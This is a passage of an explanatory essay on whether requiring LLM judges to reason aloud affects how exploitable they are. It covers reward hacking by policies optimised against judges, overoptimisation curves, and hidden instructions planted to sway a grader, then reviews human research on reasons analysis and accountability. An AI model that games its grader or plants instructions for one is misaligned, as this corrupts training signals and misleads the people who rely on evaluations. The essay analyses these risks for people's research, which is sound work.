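# Does requiring AI evaluators to reason aloud make their judgments more or less exploitable?

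## What does it mean for an AI judge to reason aloud, and to be exploitable?

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades another model's output. It receives a task, one or more outputs and instructions about what counts as good, and it returns a score, a ranking or a choice between two outputs. Many developers now make the judge write out a chain of reasoning before its verdict, hoping that working through an answer will help it catch more mistakes. Two training experiments published in 2026 gave opposite results on whether this also makes the judge harder to fool.

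### Where developers use judges

Benchmarks are the most familiar case. A machine can easily mark a multiple-choice exam, but not an essay or a long report. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE compare an output with a reference answer, and *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) notes that they capture only limited aspects of quality. Human graders are more reliable, but *ATLAS* (2025), which presents a benchmark of difficult science questions, describes their work as costly and hard to scale.

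Judges also perform "best-of-N" selection, in which a model writes N answers to the same question and the user sees only the one the judge scores highest.

Judges are also used in training. In reinforcement learning, a model (the policy) produces outputs, and the training procedure makes high-scoring outputs more probable. A judge that supplies the scores serves as a reward model. *SIMA 2* (2025), for example, describes an agent that acts in virtual worlds. Google's Gemini model rates a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 or more counts as success.

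Reinforcement learning works best with an exact checker, such as a known final answer in mathematics or unit tests for code. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) points out that no such checker exists for partial credit, open-ended answers or most of alignment, so developers fall back on learned rewards, which are fragile. Some developers combine the two, as in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which weights a judge's rubric score and a rule-based check nine to one. The rule-based check is meant to guard against reward hacking, in which a policy earns higher scores without getting better at the task.

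### The two kinds of judge

Write x for the prompt, a and b for two outputs, v for the verdict and J for the judge. An answer-only judge draws its verdict directly:

v ∼ J(· | x, a, b)

A reasoning judge first draws a rationale z, and then a verdict that depends on it:

z ∼ J(· | x, a, b), then v ∼ J(· | x, a, b, z)

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) define their two types of judge this way in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. The same split applies to a judge that scores one output at a time.

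The probability that a reasoning judge prefers output a is its probability of preferring a after each rationale it might write, averaged over the rationales according to how likely it is to write each one. Developers approximate this average by sampling several rationales and averaging the results. The judge uses the outputs both when it writes a rationale and when it gives a verdict, so they can sway the verdict directly or through the reasoning.

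*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how reasoning aloud can help a judge catch an error. A man cancels a $60 cable package and pays for three streaming services at $10 each, with 20% off two of them. The candidate solution overlooks the word "each", charges him for one discounted service instead of two, and concludes that he saves $42 (the right answer is $34). A conventional reward model, which outputs only a number, gave this solution a correctness score of 0.999. The reasoning judge worked out the price of the bundle, found the mismatch, and scored the solution 0.0015.

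### How developers train them

*Generative Verifiers* (August 2024) is an early landmark in this line of work. DeepSeek-GRM followed in April 2025, in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), and *J1* in May (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Between them, these projects and their successors use three recipes, often in combination.

The simplest way to train a judge is to have it imitate labels. The developer shows the model many outputs with known verdicts and trains it to predict the verdict. Most answer-only judges are trained this way.

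A reasoning judge can be trained on a stronger judge's reasoning. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b grade outputs from 0 to 9, then trained much smaller models to reproduce both its reasoning and its scores.

The other option is reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts. This requires cases where the right verdict is known, which Whitehouse and colleagues constructed. For everyday chat prompts, they had a model answer a garbled version of the instruction, so its response was worse by construction. For mathematics, they used solutions that missed the known answer. The judge reasoned before choosing between two responses and received a reward of 1 for choosing correctly. In a stricter version, it had to choose correctly with the pair shown in both orders. DeepSeek-GRM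 writes its own principles for each question, then uses them to critique and score the responses. It receives a reward of plus 1 if its scores match the known ranking and minus 1 if they don't.

Whether imitation or reinforcement learning helps more seems to depend on the set-up. Raychev and colleagues found that a judge with 4 billion parameters agreed with their reference labels 60.0% of the time before training, 64.7% after learning to imitate a larger model's reasoning, and 83.2% after reinforcement learning. In the gpt-oss experiment, imitation produced most of the improvement, and reinforcement learning mainly cut the rate of malformed outputs from 5–10% to under 1%.

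J1 and DeepSeek-GRM both base the reward on the verdict, not on the quality of the reasons. Training will therefore reinforce rationales that tend to come before correct verdicts, whether or not they are sound arguments.

### Four different requirements

"Make the judge give reasons" can mean at least four things, and the evidence on one does not automatically carry over to the others.

Thinking before the verdict is what the reasoning judge did with the cable bill. The rationale comes first and can change the outcome.

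If a judge picks output b and explains why only when a user asks, the explanation cannot have influenced the choice. But even text written before a verdict can be a justification rather than reasoning if the model already has the answer. To get training examples for hard cases, Liu and colleagues, who developed DeepSeek-GRM, sometimes put the correct choice into the prompt and asked for a critique followed by scores. They found that the model sometimes took shortcuts in the critique, especially on reasoning tasks.

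Being held to account means that someone else examines the reasons and that the result has consequences. In *EnGRICH* (2026), a second model receives the judge's critique with the final choice removed and checks it against a list of points that a well-grounded comparison should address. In *Rationale Matters* (2026), independent models check the quality of the judge's written criteria during its training. Both are forms of process accountability, which concerns how a judge reached its verdict. Rewarding a judge only for correct verdicts is closer to outcome accountability.

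A judge solves the task independently when it produces an answer from the prompt alone, s ∼ J(· | x), before seeing the candidate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Length Scaling*, build some of their training examples by having a model first solve the problem and then rewrite its judgments to rest on that solution. The finished judge, however, sees the prompt and both outputs before it writes anything, so its own solution is not strictly independent. Commit-first judging solves this problem by requiring the judge to write its own answer before comparing it with the candidate.

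### Three grades of exploitability

The mildest grade of exploitability is bias from irrelevant cues, such as an output's length or position, which can mislead a judge without anyone intending it. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) asked two small open models, at successive stages of their training, which of two stories was more creative. Longer stories won more often after training than before it. For one of the models, OLMo-2, the measured disagreement between verdicts on the same stories in opposite orders rose from 0.15 to 0.37.

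Deliberate manipulation is worse, because someone who expects a model to grade a text can add material aimed at the grader, such as a hidden instruction to prefer this response. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, reviewed 45 studies of judges in security settings and treat attacks on the judge as a separate category. The attacks can be simple. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* cites work in which single tokens, a word or less of text, were enough to fool a judge.

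Optimisation is the hardest form of exploitation for a judge to withstand. It can exploit a weak spot without anyone intending it or knowing where the weak spot is. The policy produces varied outputs, the judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more common. If the policy even occasionally produces an odd phrasing that earns an undeserved 9 out of 10, training will amplify it.

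A static test, meaning a fixed set of outputs with known labels, can measure bias and can include known attacks. It is a poor guide to how a judge will hold up under optimisation, because the outputs that matter do not exist until a policy has trained against that particular judge. Those outputs are likely to be off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the judge's training or testing. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that many reward models, particularly conventional ones that output only a number, still generalise unreliably to new domains, difficulty levels and reasoning formats. Raychev and colleagues' judges, for example, learned from pairs of stories that people had posted on Reddit, then had to rank stories by a language model that changed with every training step.

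### Measuring the damage with a gold evaluator

To detect reward hacking, a researcher needs a measure of quality that the policy is not trained against. Human ratings are expensive in the quantities required. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense with a method that later experiments still copy. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard, treating its scores as true quality. They had it label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised policies against a proxy and used the gold model only to measure how good the policies' outputs were.

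The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. This is Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from where they started. For best-of-n selection, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

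where α reflects the early gains and β the cost of over-optimisation. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, and past that point more selection makes the outputs worse. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how much the amount of labelled data helps. Their answer is: slowly. The distance a policy can usefully travel grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times the data adds about 2.3 units of KL divergence.

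None of Gao's judges wrote reasons. The two 2026 experiments mentioned at the start apply Gao's design to judges that do, and the two experiments use different gold evaluators. Liu, Yu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model, and avoided Qwen3 models for that role because their smaller judges were Qwen3 models. Raychev and colleagues took their gold evaluator, judges and policies all from Qwen3. Their gold evaluator gives verdicts without reasoning, and it matched Reddit voters' preferences on 79% of held-out story pairs.

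A gold evaluator is still a model, so a policy that fools both it and the training judge will look excellent. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls it circular to use the same judge family for both the reward and the final evaluation, and recommends a separate judge or human ratings.

### Why 95% accuracy can fail more than half the time

Suppose that 5% of a policy's outputs are bad but fool the judge into giving them top marks, and that the judge is right about everything else, so its accuracy is 95%. If we draw 16 outputs for one prompt, as the training run in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) does, the chance that none of them fools the judge is 0.95^16, or about 44%. So about 56% of batches contain at least one output that fools the judge, and with 64 draws the figure is 96%. If these outputs score higher than the rest, best-of-16 selection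 picks a bad answer more often than not.

Some systems only ask the judge to accept or reject each output, then pick at random among the accepted ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the success rate for this case. It rises with the number of samples towards a ceiling, which is the share of accepted outputs that are actually good. If half of the policy's outputs are good and the judge accepts all of those plus the 5% that fool it, the ceiling is 0.50/0.55, or 91%. On a hard task where only 5% of outputs are good and another 5% fool the judge, the ceiling drops to 50%. It drops because there are far fewer good outputs among those accepted, even though the judge's false-positive rate, the share of bad outputs that it accepts, is lower in the hard case (about 5%, against 10%).

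The 56% figure also holds only if fooling outputs are spread evenly over prompts. If they cluster on a few prompts, fewer batches contain one, but the judge fails repeatedly on those prompts. Errors do cluster in practice. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fooled at least six of eight LLM judges, so a bigger panel would often repeat the mistake.

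Under reinforcement learning, the 5% tends to grow. GRPO, a common method, compares each output's score with the average for its batch and makes the above-average outputs more likely. An output that fools the judge into giving it top marks is usually above average, so the next batch will tend to contain more like it. The accuracy measured before training then no longer describes how well the judge performs on the outputs it is grading.

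## When does giving reasons make people's judgments worse?

Developers who make an AI judge reason aloud expect the reasons to improve its verdict. Psychologists have been testing the same expectation on people since the 1980s with a procedure called reasons analysis. One group explains why they feel as they do about something before judging it, while a control group judges it without giving reasons first. Giving reasons improves people's judgments on some tasks but worsens them on others, mostly matters of taste.

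### Jams and courses

The best-known experiment comes from Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991). They had 49 college students taste five strawberry jams and rate how much they liked each one. Before the rating, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. The other half wrote down their reasons for something irrelevant, their choice of university major. Trained tasters had ranked the jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45, according to a teaching guide to the experiment from JoVE, a publisher of science videos.

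The correlation between the control students' ranking of the jams and the experts' was 0.55, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Among students who had analysed their reasons, it was only 0.11.

With just five jams, though, a small difference in ranking can change the rank correlation a lot. A student who matches the experts except for swapping the best and third-best jams scores 0.6, while one who swaps the best and fourth-best scores 0.1. Averaging over about two dozen students in each group makes the figures more stable, but this was a small experiment.

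The second experiment was larger and closer to a real decision. It asked 243 students about courses they could take the following semester. One group analysed their reasons for feeling as they did about the courses, another rated every attribute of every course, and a control group did neither. Both exercises led to choices that agreed less than the control group's with "expert opinion", which here meant the evaluations that students had given the courses.

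A student who disagrees with professional tasters may not have made a mistake. If the experts like brand A and a shopper likes brand B, the shopper loses nothing by buying B. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede this point about Wilson and Schooler's earlier work, so they tested whether people who gave reasons came to regret their own choices.

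### How reasons could mislead

The proposed mechanism starts from the idea that people often don't know everything that influences their judgments. For example, someone may like a Monet painting immediately but be unable to tell just by introspection how much each of its many features contributed to that reaction.

When an experimenter asks a viewer why they like or dislike a painting, the features that come to mind tend to be easy to put into words and sound like sensible reasons. In Wilson and colleagues' example, a viewer whose first reaction was positive thinks that some of the colours are not very pleasing and that the subject, a haystack, is rather boring. The viewer then adopts the opinion that these reasons imply and rates the painting lower.

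A simple formula helps here. Suppose that a person's liking for something is a weighted sum of its features:

L = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is how much of a feature the object has, and each w is how much that feature counts. Giving reasons changes the w's, even though the person has learned nothing new about the object. Features that are easy to talk about count for more, and those that mattered but are hard to describe count for less.

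This does harm only if the old weights were reasonably good, which Wilson and colleagues assume is often true of everyday preferences, and if the reasons favour a different verdict. Someone who likes a painting and wrongly credits the colours will go on liking it, so a false reason that agrees with the first reaction is harmless. Giving reasons should also do little damage to people's opinions of a can opener, because there are few plausible reasons for liking one and they are probably the real ones.

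By the same logic, examining one's reasons can help when the first reaction is a bad guide. Wilson and colleagues give racial prejudice as an example, and they stress that their results are not an argument against self-reflection in general.

### Rating everything flattens the differences

The students who rated every attribute of every course also made worse choices, but Wilson and Schooler explain this result differently. They say that considering many attributes makes people's judgments more moderate, so people see less difference between the options.

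In a made-up example of how this could happen, a student who cares mostly about teaching compares two courses on ten attributes. The first course scores 9 out of 10 for teaching and the second scores 4, and both average 5.5 on the other nine. Judged mostly on teaching, the courses are nearly five points apart. If the student rates all ten attributes and weights them equally, the courses average 5.85 and 5.35, a gap of half a point. A few careless ratings could then reverse the student's choice.

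Giving reasons seems to change which things people prefer without weakening their preferences. If it weakened them, people's highest and lowest ratings would move closer together. Wilson and Schooler found no such narrowing among students who gave reasons, and there was none in the later experiment with posters. In several other studies, people who gave reasons were no less confident in their preferences than people who didn't.

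### Posters that students regretted

To avoid the problem of expert standards, Wilson and colleagues let people live with their choices. Forty-three female students at the University of Virginia looked at five posters. Two were art and three were humorous (a cartoon of animals in a hot-air balloon and two captioned photographs of cats). Roughly half of the students wrote about why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their major and career plans. All then rated the posters from 1 to 9. Afterwards, the experimenter surprised the students by letting each choose one poster to take home.

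| Poster | Average rating, control group | Average rating, reasons group | Chosen by control group | Chosen by reasons group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet, water lilies | 7.48 | 6.59 | 62% | 41% |
| Van Gogh, irises | 6.62 | 5.50 | 33% | 23% |
| Animals in a balloon | 3.88 | 6.17 | 0% | 9% |
| Cat, "Gimme a Break" | 4.00 | 5.39 | 0% | 18% |
| Cat, "One Step at a Time" | 3.76 | 4.83 | 5% | 9% |

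In the control group 20 of 21 students took an art poster, against 14 of 22 in the reasons group.

About 25 days later, a different experimenter phoned the students. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and meant to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it. On a standardised measure combining their answers, the control group averaged 0.26 and the reasons group −0.26. When they chose their posters, students in the reasons group had liked them at least as much as control students liked theirs. Wilson and colleagues infer that the reasons faded from memory and the students' usual taste came back.

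The students' written reasons fit this account. They gave about twice as many reasons for liking a humorous poster as for disliking it (1.95 against 0.92). For the art posters, the gap was smaller (1.59 against 1.20). It seems to be easier to explain what is good about a funny cat poster than about a Monet. The opinion expressed in a student's reasons also strongly predicted her later ratings, with an average correlation of 0.93.

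A correlation like that could also arise if students who suspect that someone will check their answers for consistency make their ratings match their reasons. Ben Newell and David Shanks, two psychologists sceptical of unconscious influences on decisions, raise this possibility about the jam experiment in *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an MIT Press Reader extract from their book *Open Minded*. They also note that most students tasted all five jams before writing about any of them, so the flavours may have blurred in memory, leaving the students to rely on whatever was easiest to recall. In an early version of the experiment, five students wrote about each jam straight after tasting it and agreed better with the experts, but five people are too few to settle the matter.

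The poster experiment largely avoids both problems. Students sat facing the posters while they wrote, so they had little to remember. The instructions said that they would not have to hand in their reasons, and the experimenter threw the sheets away before the rating began. Students put their ratings through a slot in a box and were alone in the room when they picked their posters, from rolled-up copies that showed only their blank backs. A wish to look consistent is also unlikely to make someone regret a poster three weeks later.

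The study was so small that if one more control student had taken a humorous poster and one fewer student in the reasons group had done so, the difference in choices would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Students who gave reasons and still took an art poster were less satisfied than control students who took one, which fits the mechanism poorly. Regret should have affected mainly the students who chose a cat or a balloon because they had given reasons. Those students were the least satisfied, but only six of them were in the follow-up. Some of the students who took an art poster may have switched between the Monet and the Van Gogh, but we can't tell from the experiment.

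Explicit reasoning does not always lead to regret. Kmett, Arkes and Jones (1999) found that people who used decision aids that made them spell out their reasons were more satisfied with their choices than people who had no such aid. A structured aid may prompt people to consider things they would forget if they were simply asked for reasons, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

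### Unstable weights and basketball games

Levine, Halberstadt and Goldstone (1996), in *Reasoning and the weighting of attributes in attitude judgments*, examined the weights more directly. Their first experiment used 64 cartoon faces that varied in six features, each with two versions, such as a straight or crooked nose. Half the participants thought about why they liked each face before rating it, and the other half just rated the faces.

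Each person rated enough faces for the researchers to use regression to estimate that person's weights, the w's in the formula above. They repeated the procedure with 60 photographs from a college yearbook. In both experiments, thinking about reasons made the weights more variable and less consistent.

In the Monet example, giving reasons pushes people towards features that are easy to talk about. In the face experiments, it also seems to have made their standards drift. A participant might focus on the nose in one face and the mouth in the next, and so hold the two faces to different standards. Identifying this flaw doesn't require an expert, because each person's ratings are compared with their own other ratings. But the inconsistency doesn't prove that any particular rating was wrong.

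Predictions offer a firmer test than preferences because they can be wrong in a way that preferences can't. *Reflections on Conscious Reflection* (Halberstadt and Wilson, 2008) illustrates this with the difference between predicting whether a sports team will win its next game and liking the team. In *Effects of Reasons Analysis on the Accuracy of Predicting Basketball Games*, Halberstadt and Levine (1999) had self-described basketball experts predict the results of real games. Those who analysed their reasons first were less accurate. Wilson and LaFleur (1995) found that analysing reasons also made people's predictions of their own behaviour less accurate, while making people more confident in them.

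The basketball result complicates the popular view that giving reasons misleads only novices, though there is some evidence for that view. Wilson, Kraft and Dunn (1989) found that giving reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics, but not of those who knew a lot. They argued that knowledgeable people hold more consistent beliefs, so whichever reasons come to mind tend to support the same view.

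The poster experiment shows the same pattern more weakly. Among students who had taken few art courses, the average rating of the art posters was 7.39 in the control group and 5.56 in the reasons group. Among those who had taken more, it was 6.25 and 6.50. But the test of whether knowledge changed the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), and the number of art courses taken is a crude measure of art knowledge. Knowledge probably helps when it gives people words for what they respond to, which it doesn't always do. A basketball fan, for example, may have a good sense of which team will win without being able to say what it is based on.

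Giving people more chances to reflect may not help either. Wilson and colleagues report that in another study, people who analysed their reasons on four occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did it once.

### Tasks on which reasons help

If giving reasons misleads people when the important features are hard to put into words, it should do less harm, or even help, when those features are easy to state. McMackin and Slovic (2000) tested this in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?* In the "intuitive" task, participants judged how much people would like various advertisements, and in the "analytic" task, they estimated facts such as the length of the Amazon River. Only some participants had to give reasons. Giving reasons made the judgments of advertisements worse and the factual estimates better.

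Giving reasons could help people estimate the length of the Amazon. Someone whose first guess is 1,000 kilometres may remember that the river crosses most of South America, consider the continent's width, and raise the guess. The reasoning adds information that the first guess left out. Similarly, in research on forecasting, MacGregor (2002) reports that people are more accurate when they split an estimate into parts, judge each part and then combine the results by a rule. No comparable method exists for predicting how much other people will like an advertisement. A person's own immediate reaction may be the best evidence available, and listing reasons can only reduce its influence on the judgment.

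*Determinants of judgment and decision making quality* (2015) tested the same idea differently. The experimenters encouraged people to think either analytically or intuitively, then gave them either multiplication problems or a task that involved judging faces. Analytical thinking improved people's multiplication and worsened their judgments of faces, and intuitive thinking did the reverse.

Explaining these results by dividing tasks into "intuitive" and "analytic" is circular if a task is called intuitive only because giving reasons made people worse at it. Both sets of researchers avoided this by classifying their tasks in advance. For a new task, a more useful test is whether someone who does it well could write down what they look for, and whether a stranger could then do it well from those notes. Arithmetic easily passes this test, and judging advertisements probably doesn't.

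Many real tasks combine several kinds of judgment. A reader assessing an essay may need to check a date, follow an argument and decide whether the prose is good. Writing out reasons could improve the first two judgments and worsen the third, so the overall score might become more or less accurate depending on how much each part counts.

### Thinking aloud and explaining

Ericsson and Simon argued in 1980 that explaining a judgment should change how people perform, but thinking aloud should not. People who think aloud say whatever passes through their minds as they work. Voicing a thought they already have takes time, but it need not alter the next thought. To explain an answer, people have to search for a reason that connects to it, which brings to mind material they would not otherwise have considered. Having to explain can also change their aim from finding the best option to finding the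 one with the best reasons behind it.

Ericsson (2002) applies the distinction to "verbal overshadowing", the finding that describing something, such as a face, can make it harder to recognise later. On this account, letting people express their thoughts freely should not affect performance, and the impairment comes from procedures that prescribe what people must put into words.

*Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) is a meta-analysis of 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke while doing a task with people who did it in silence. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (r = −0.03). Describing or explaining did affect it, and people who explained themselves did better on average than people who worked in silence. Both kinds of speaking tended to slow people down.

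The meta-analysis looked at objectively measurable performance, so the average improvement it found is little evidence about preferences and doesn't contradict the jam experiment. It agrees with what McMackin and Slovic found on their analytic task. The near-zero average effect of thinking aloud can hide exceptions. In some experiments on recognising faces and on insight puzzles, in which the solution tends to arrive suddenly, people did worse when they talked as they worked.

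Research on feelings supports a similar distinction. According to Wilson and colleagues, people who focus on how they feel about something, without trying to explain the feeling, do not show the attitude changes that analyzing reasons produces. Focusing on a feeling can even strengthen it, so the harm seems to come from having to explain it.

### Which findings have held up

The jam experiment became famous partly as support for a bolder idea, that people make better decisions when they don't consciously think about them. The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues argued that unconscious thought can handle more information than conscious thought and weighs it better. In one early study, participants read 40 facts about four imaginary cars, one fact at a time. The best car was chosen by 60% of those who then spent a few minutes on anagrams, but by only 25% of those who spent the time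 thinking about the cars, which is no better than picking at random.

That effect has not held up. Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) tried to reproduce it with almost 400 participants, varying the difficulty of the distracting task, the time allowed and the complexity of the choice. About 60% chose the best option whether or not they had been distracted, according to the MIT Press Reader extract. A meta-analysis showed that the earlier support had come from fairly small studies. In other experiments, participants rated how important each attribute was to them, and most chose the option that best matched their own ratings, whether they had thought consciously, been distracted or answered at once.

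None of this refutes Wilson and Schooler. They compared people who explained their preferences with people who didn't, and concluded only that "at least at times, the unexamined choice is worth making". Control students who tasted and rated the jams may well have been thinking consciously. But the failed effect is also a reason for caution about the jam experiment, because the research on both used small samples and had someone other than the chooser define the best option. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that psychologists have often overlooked ordinary explanations for landmark results and have been too quick to accept conclusions that match their intuitions.

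There is strong evidence that explaining a judgment can change it, both from a large meta-analysis and from the experiments with jams, posters and faces. There is also decent evidence that explaining can make judgments worse when people cannot easily say what matters. Wilson's group, Halberstadt and Levine, and McMackin and Slovic all found this, using different materials and different standards of quality. The size of the harm is uncertain because the most striking figures come from studies of a few dozen students each. The evidence that expertise protects people is weaker still, and the basketball experiment counts against that idea.

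## When does having to justify a judgment improve it?

The students who explained their taste in posters wrote reasons that nobody would read. Outside the laboratory, people usually give their reasons to someone, as a doctor does to a colleague or an analyst to a minister. That makes them accountable. Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015) point out in *An accountability account* that people are accountable as long as they think someone might evaluate their judgment, even if nobody does.

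Accountability sometimes makes people judge more carefully, but it can also make them defend a mistake or read meaning into irrelevant facts.

### The conditions that matter

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and identified when accountability is most likely to make people think hard and criticise their own reasoning. People should learn about it before they form an opinion, and the audience should:

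- hold views that they don't know
- be well informed
- care about accuracy
- care about how they reached the judgment, more than about any particular result
- have a legitimate reason for asking

Having to justify a judgment can improve it if people know about the requirement before they decide, because once they have taken a position, they tend to spend their effort defending it.

The easiest way to satisfy an audience is to agree with it, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock calls the acceptability heuristic. People who don't know what the audience thinks can't do this, so they have to imagine objections from several directions, which Tetlock calls pre-emptive self-criticism. They will prepare for better objections if they expect the audience to know enough to notice a weak argument and to want the right answer rather than amusement.

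People asked to justify their method are answering for something they can control, whereas results often depend partly on luck. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, describe a common argument that pressure to deliver results raises stress and makes thinking more rigid. They also note that people react badly to controls that treat them as lazy or incompetent, which helps explain why legitimacy matters. The wording of the request could also make a difference, because "justify your views" sounds accusatory and "help us to understand why you see things as you do" sounds curious.

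These conditions are hard to meet, because most employees know what their boss thinks, and many learn only after a decision has gone wrong that they must explain it. City Ethics' *Summer Reading*, which discusses the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's account of this research, adds that Tetlock's experiments involved no self-interest or strong emotions. People with a stake in the answer may not think open-mindedly even when all the conditions are met.

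### Before or after the evidence

People often give too much weight to whatever they read first, which psychologists call a primacy effect. Tetlock (1983) tested for this by having people read the evidence in a murder case, with the same facts in different orders, and judge the defendant's guilt. Telling people they would have to justify their judgments eliminated the primacy effect and improved their memory of the evidence, according to Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's early work, notes that this worked only when people were told before they saw the evidence.

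In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, Tetlock and Kim (1987) studied predictions that they could mark as right or wrong. Participants saw how real people had answered 16 items of a personality test, then predicted the same people's answers to another 16. One group believed its responses were anonymous. A second group learned before seeing the first 16 answers that it would have to justify its predictions, and a third learned this only after seeing them.

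The group that knew beforehand made more accurate predictions than either of the others. Its confidence was also more realistic. (Someone with perfectly realistic confidence is right 80% of the time when they say they are 80% sure.)

The people who found out late that they would have to justify their predictions did worse than those who knew from the start, even though both groups had seen the same answers and had the same reason to be careful when predicting. Accountability therefore seems to help mainly by changing how people take in evidence, and trying harder at the end doesn't make up for a careless first reading.

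Having to justify a judgment doesn't always make it more accurate. Ruscio (2000) had 112 people make clinical predictions. Accountability made their confidence more appropriate in some conditions but was unrelated to their accuracy.

### Known audiences and fixed positions

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their opinions on affirmative action, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some believed their answers were anonymous. The others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation, and either knew nothing about this person's politics or believed the person was consistently liberal or conservative.

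Some participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before stating an opinion, and the rest wrote them down afterwards. The stated opinions would go to the conversation partner, but the written thoughts were confidential. Scorers rated the complexity of the thoughts from 1 to 7. Someone who says only that the death penalty is barbaric scores 1. A score of 3 requires at least two considerations, such as wanting to punish the worst crimes but worrying about executing an innocent person.

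| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, opinion first | Opinion, thoughts first | Opinion, opinion first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (anonymous) | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Opinions run from 1 to 7, and higher numbers are more liberal.

People wrote the most complex thoughts when they didn't know the audience's views and hadn't yet stated an opinion. Their average complexity score was still only 2.05, and a score of 2 means little more than a hint of a second consideration. The experiment also can't show that these people reached better opinions, because there is no agreed right answer on the death penalty.

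When people knew the audience's politics, their opinions moved towards it, by about 0.7 points for a liberal audience and 0.4 for a conservative one. This happened only among people who wrote down their thoughts first, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected it to be a shortcut that takes almost no thought. The thoughts they wrote down were confidential, but leaned the same way. Those expecting a liberal audience listed an average of 0.49 conservative thoughts per issue, compared with 0.93 for those expecting a conservative one.

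People seem to have imagined the conversation, thought of points the other person would accept, and partly persuaded themselves. Adjusting for the content of their thoughts reduced the shift in opinions but didn't eliminate it, so some of the shift may have been insincere.

Among people who stated their opinions first, accountability made their thoughts simpler, whichever audience they expected. They mostly came up with reasons why they were right. Tetlock calls this defensive bolstering, and told Beck (2017) in an interview that it is when "you really hunker down and raise the defenses". Committing to an opinion wasn't enough to cause it, because anonymous participants wrote about equally complex thoughts whether they stated their opinions before or after writing them.

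Accountability can have the same effect on decisions about resources. Tetlock and colleagues cite an experiment by Fox and Staw (1979), in which decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board.

In *Do the Right Thing* (Brown, 1999), account managers, researchers and creative staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Agency staff usually have a good idea of what those people want, so the condition that the audience's views are unknown will rarely hold there.

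### Making too much of irrelevant facts

Accountability can make people's judgments worse even when they don't know what their audience wants. Tetlock and Boettger asked 160 students to predict the grade average of a student called Robert. Some learned only how many hours a week he studied (3 or 31). Others also learned irrelevant facts, such as that he was cheerful, played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, and had never dated anyone for longer than two months. In a pretest, at least 80% of raters had judged each of these facts useless for the prediction.

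In a weighted sum like the one for liking a painting, a useless fact has a weight of zero, so adding it should leave the prediction unchanged. In practice, it pulls people's predictions towards the average, which psychologists call the dilution effect. One explanation is that people judge how closely Robert resembles a typical poor student. If they know only that he studies for three hours a week, the resemblance is strong. Learning that he is also cheerful and plays tennis weakens it, because those details aren't part of the stereotype.

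The experimenters told participants to predict a grade average of 3.0 if they felt they had no useful information. Among anonymous participants, the irrelevant facts reduced the average distance of the predictions from 3.0 by 45%, from 0.58 to 0.32. Among those who expected to discuss their impressions in a recorded interview, the distance fell by 82%, from 0.62 to 0.11, which means they made almost no use of the one relevant fact.

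The same pattern appeared when the participants estimated how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser. Irrelevant facts moved their estimates closer to the midpoint of an 11-point scale. The distance from the midpoint fell from 2.35 points to 1.45 for anonymous participants, and from 2.55 to 0.45 for accountable participants.

Accountable participants used more of the information they were given, whether or not it was useful. When Tetlock and Boettger gave some participants extra relevant facts, such as that Robert enjoyed intellectual activities as well as studying for 31 hours, accountable participants made more extreme predictions than anonymous ones. This ruled out the simpler explanation that accountable people avoid extreme predictions to be safe.

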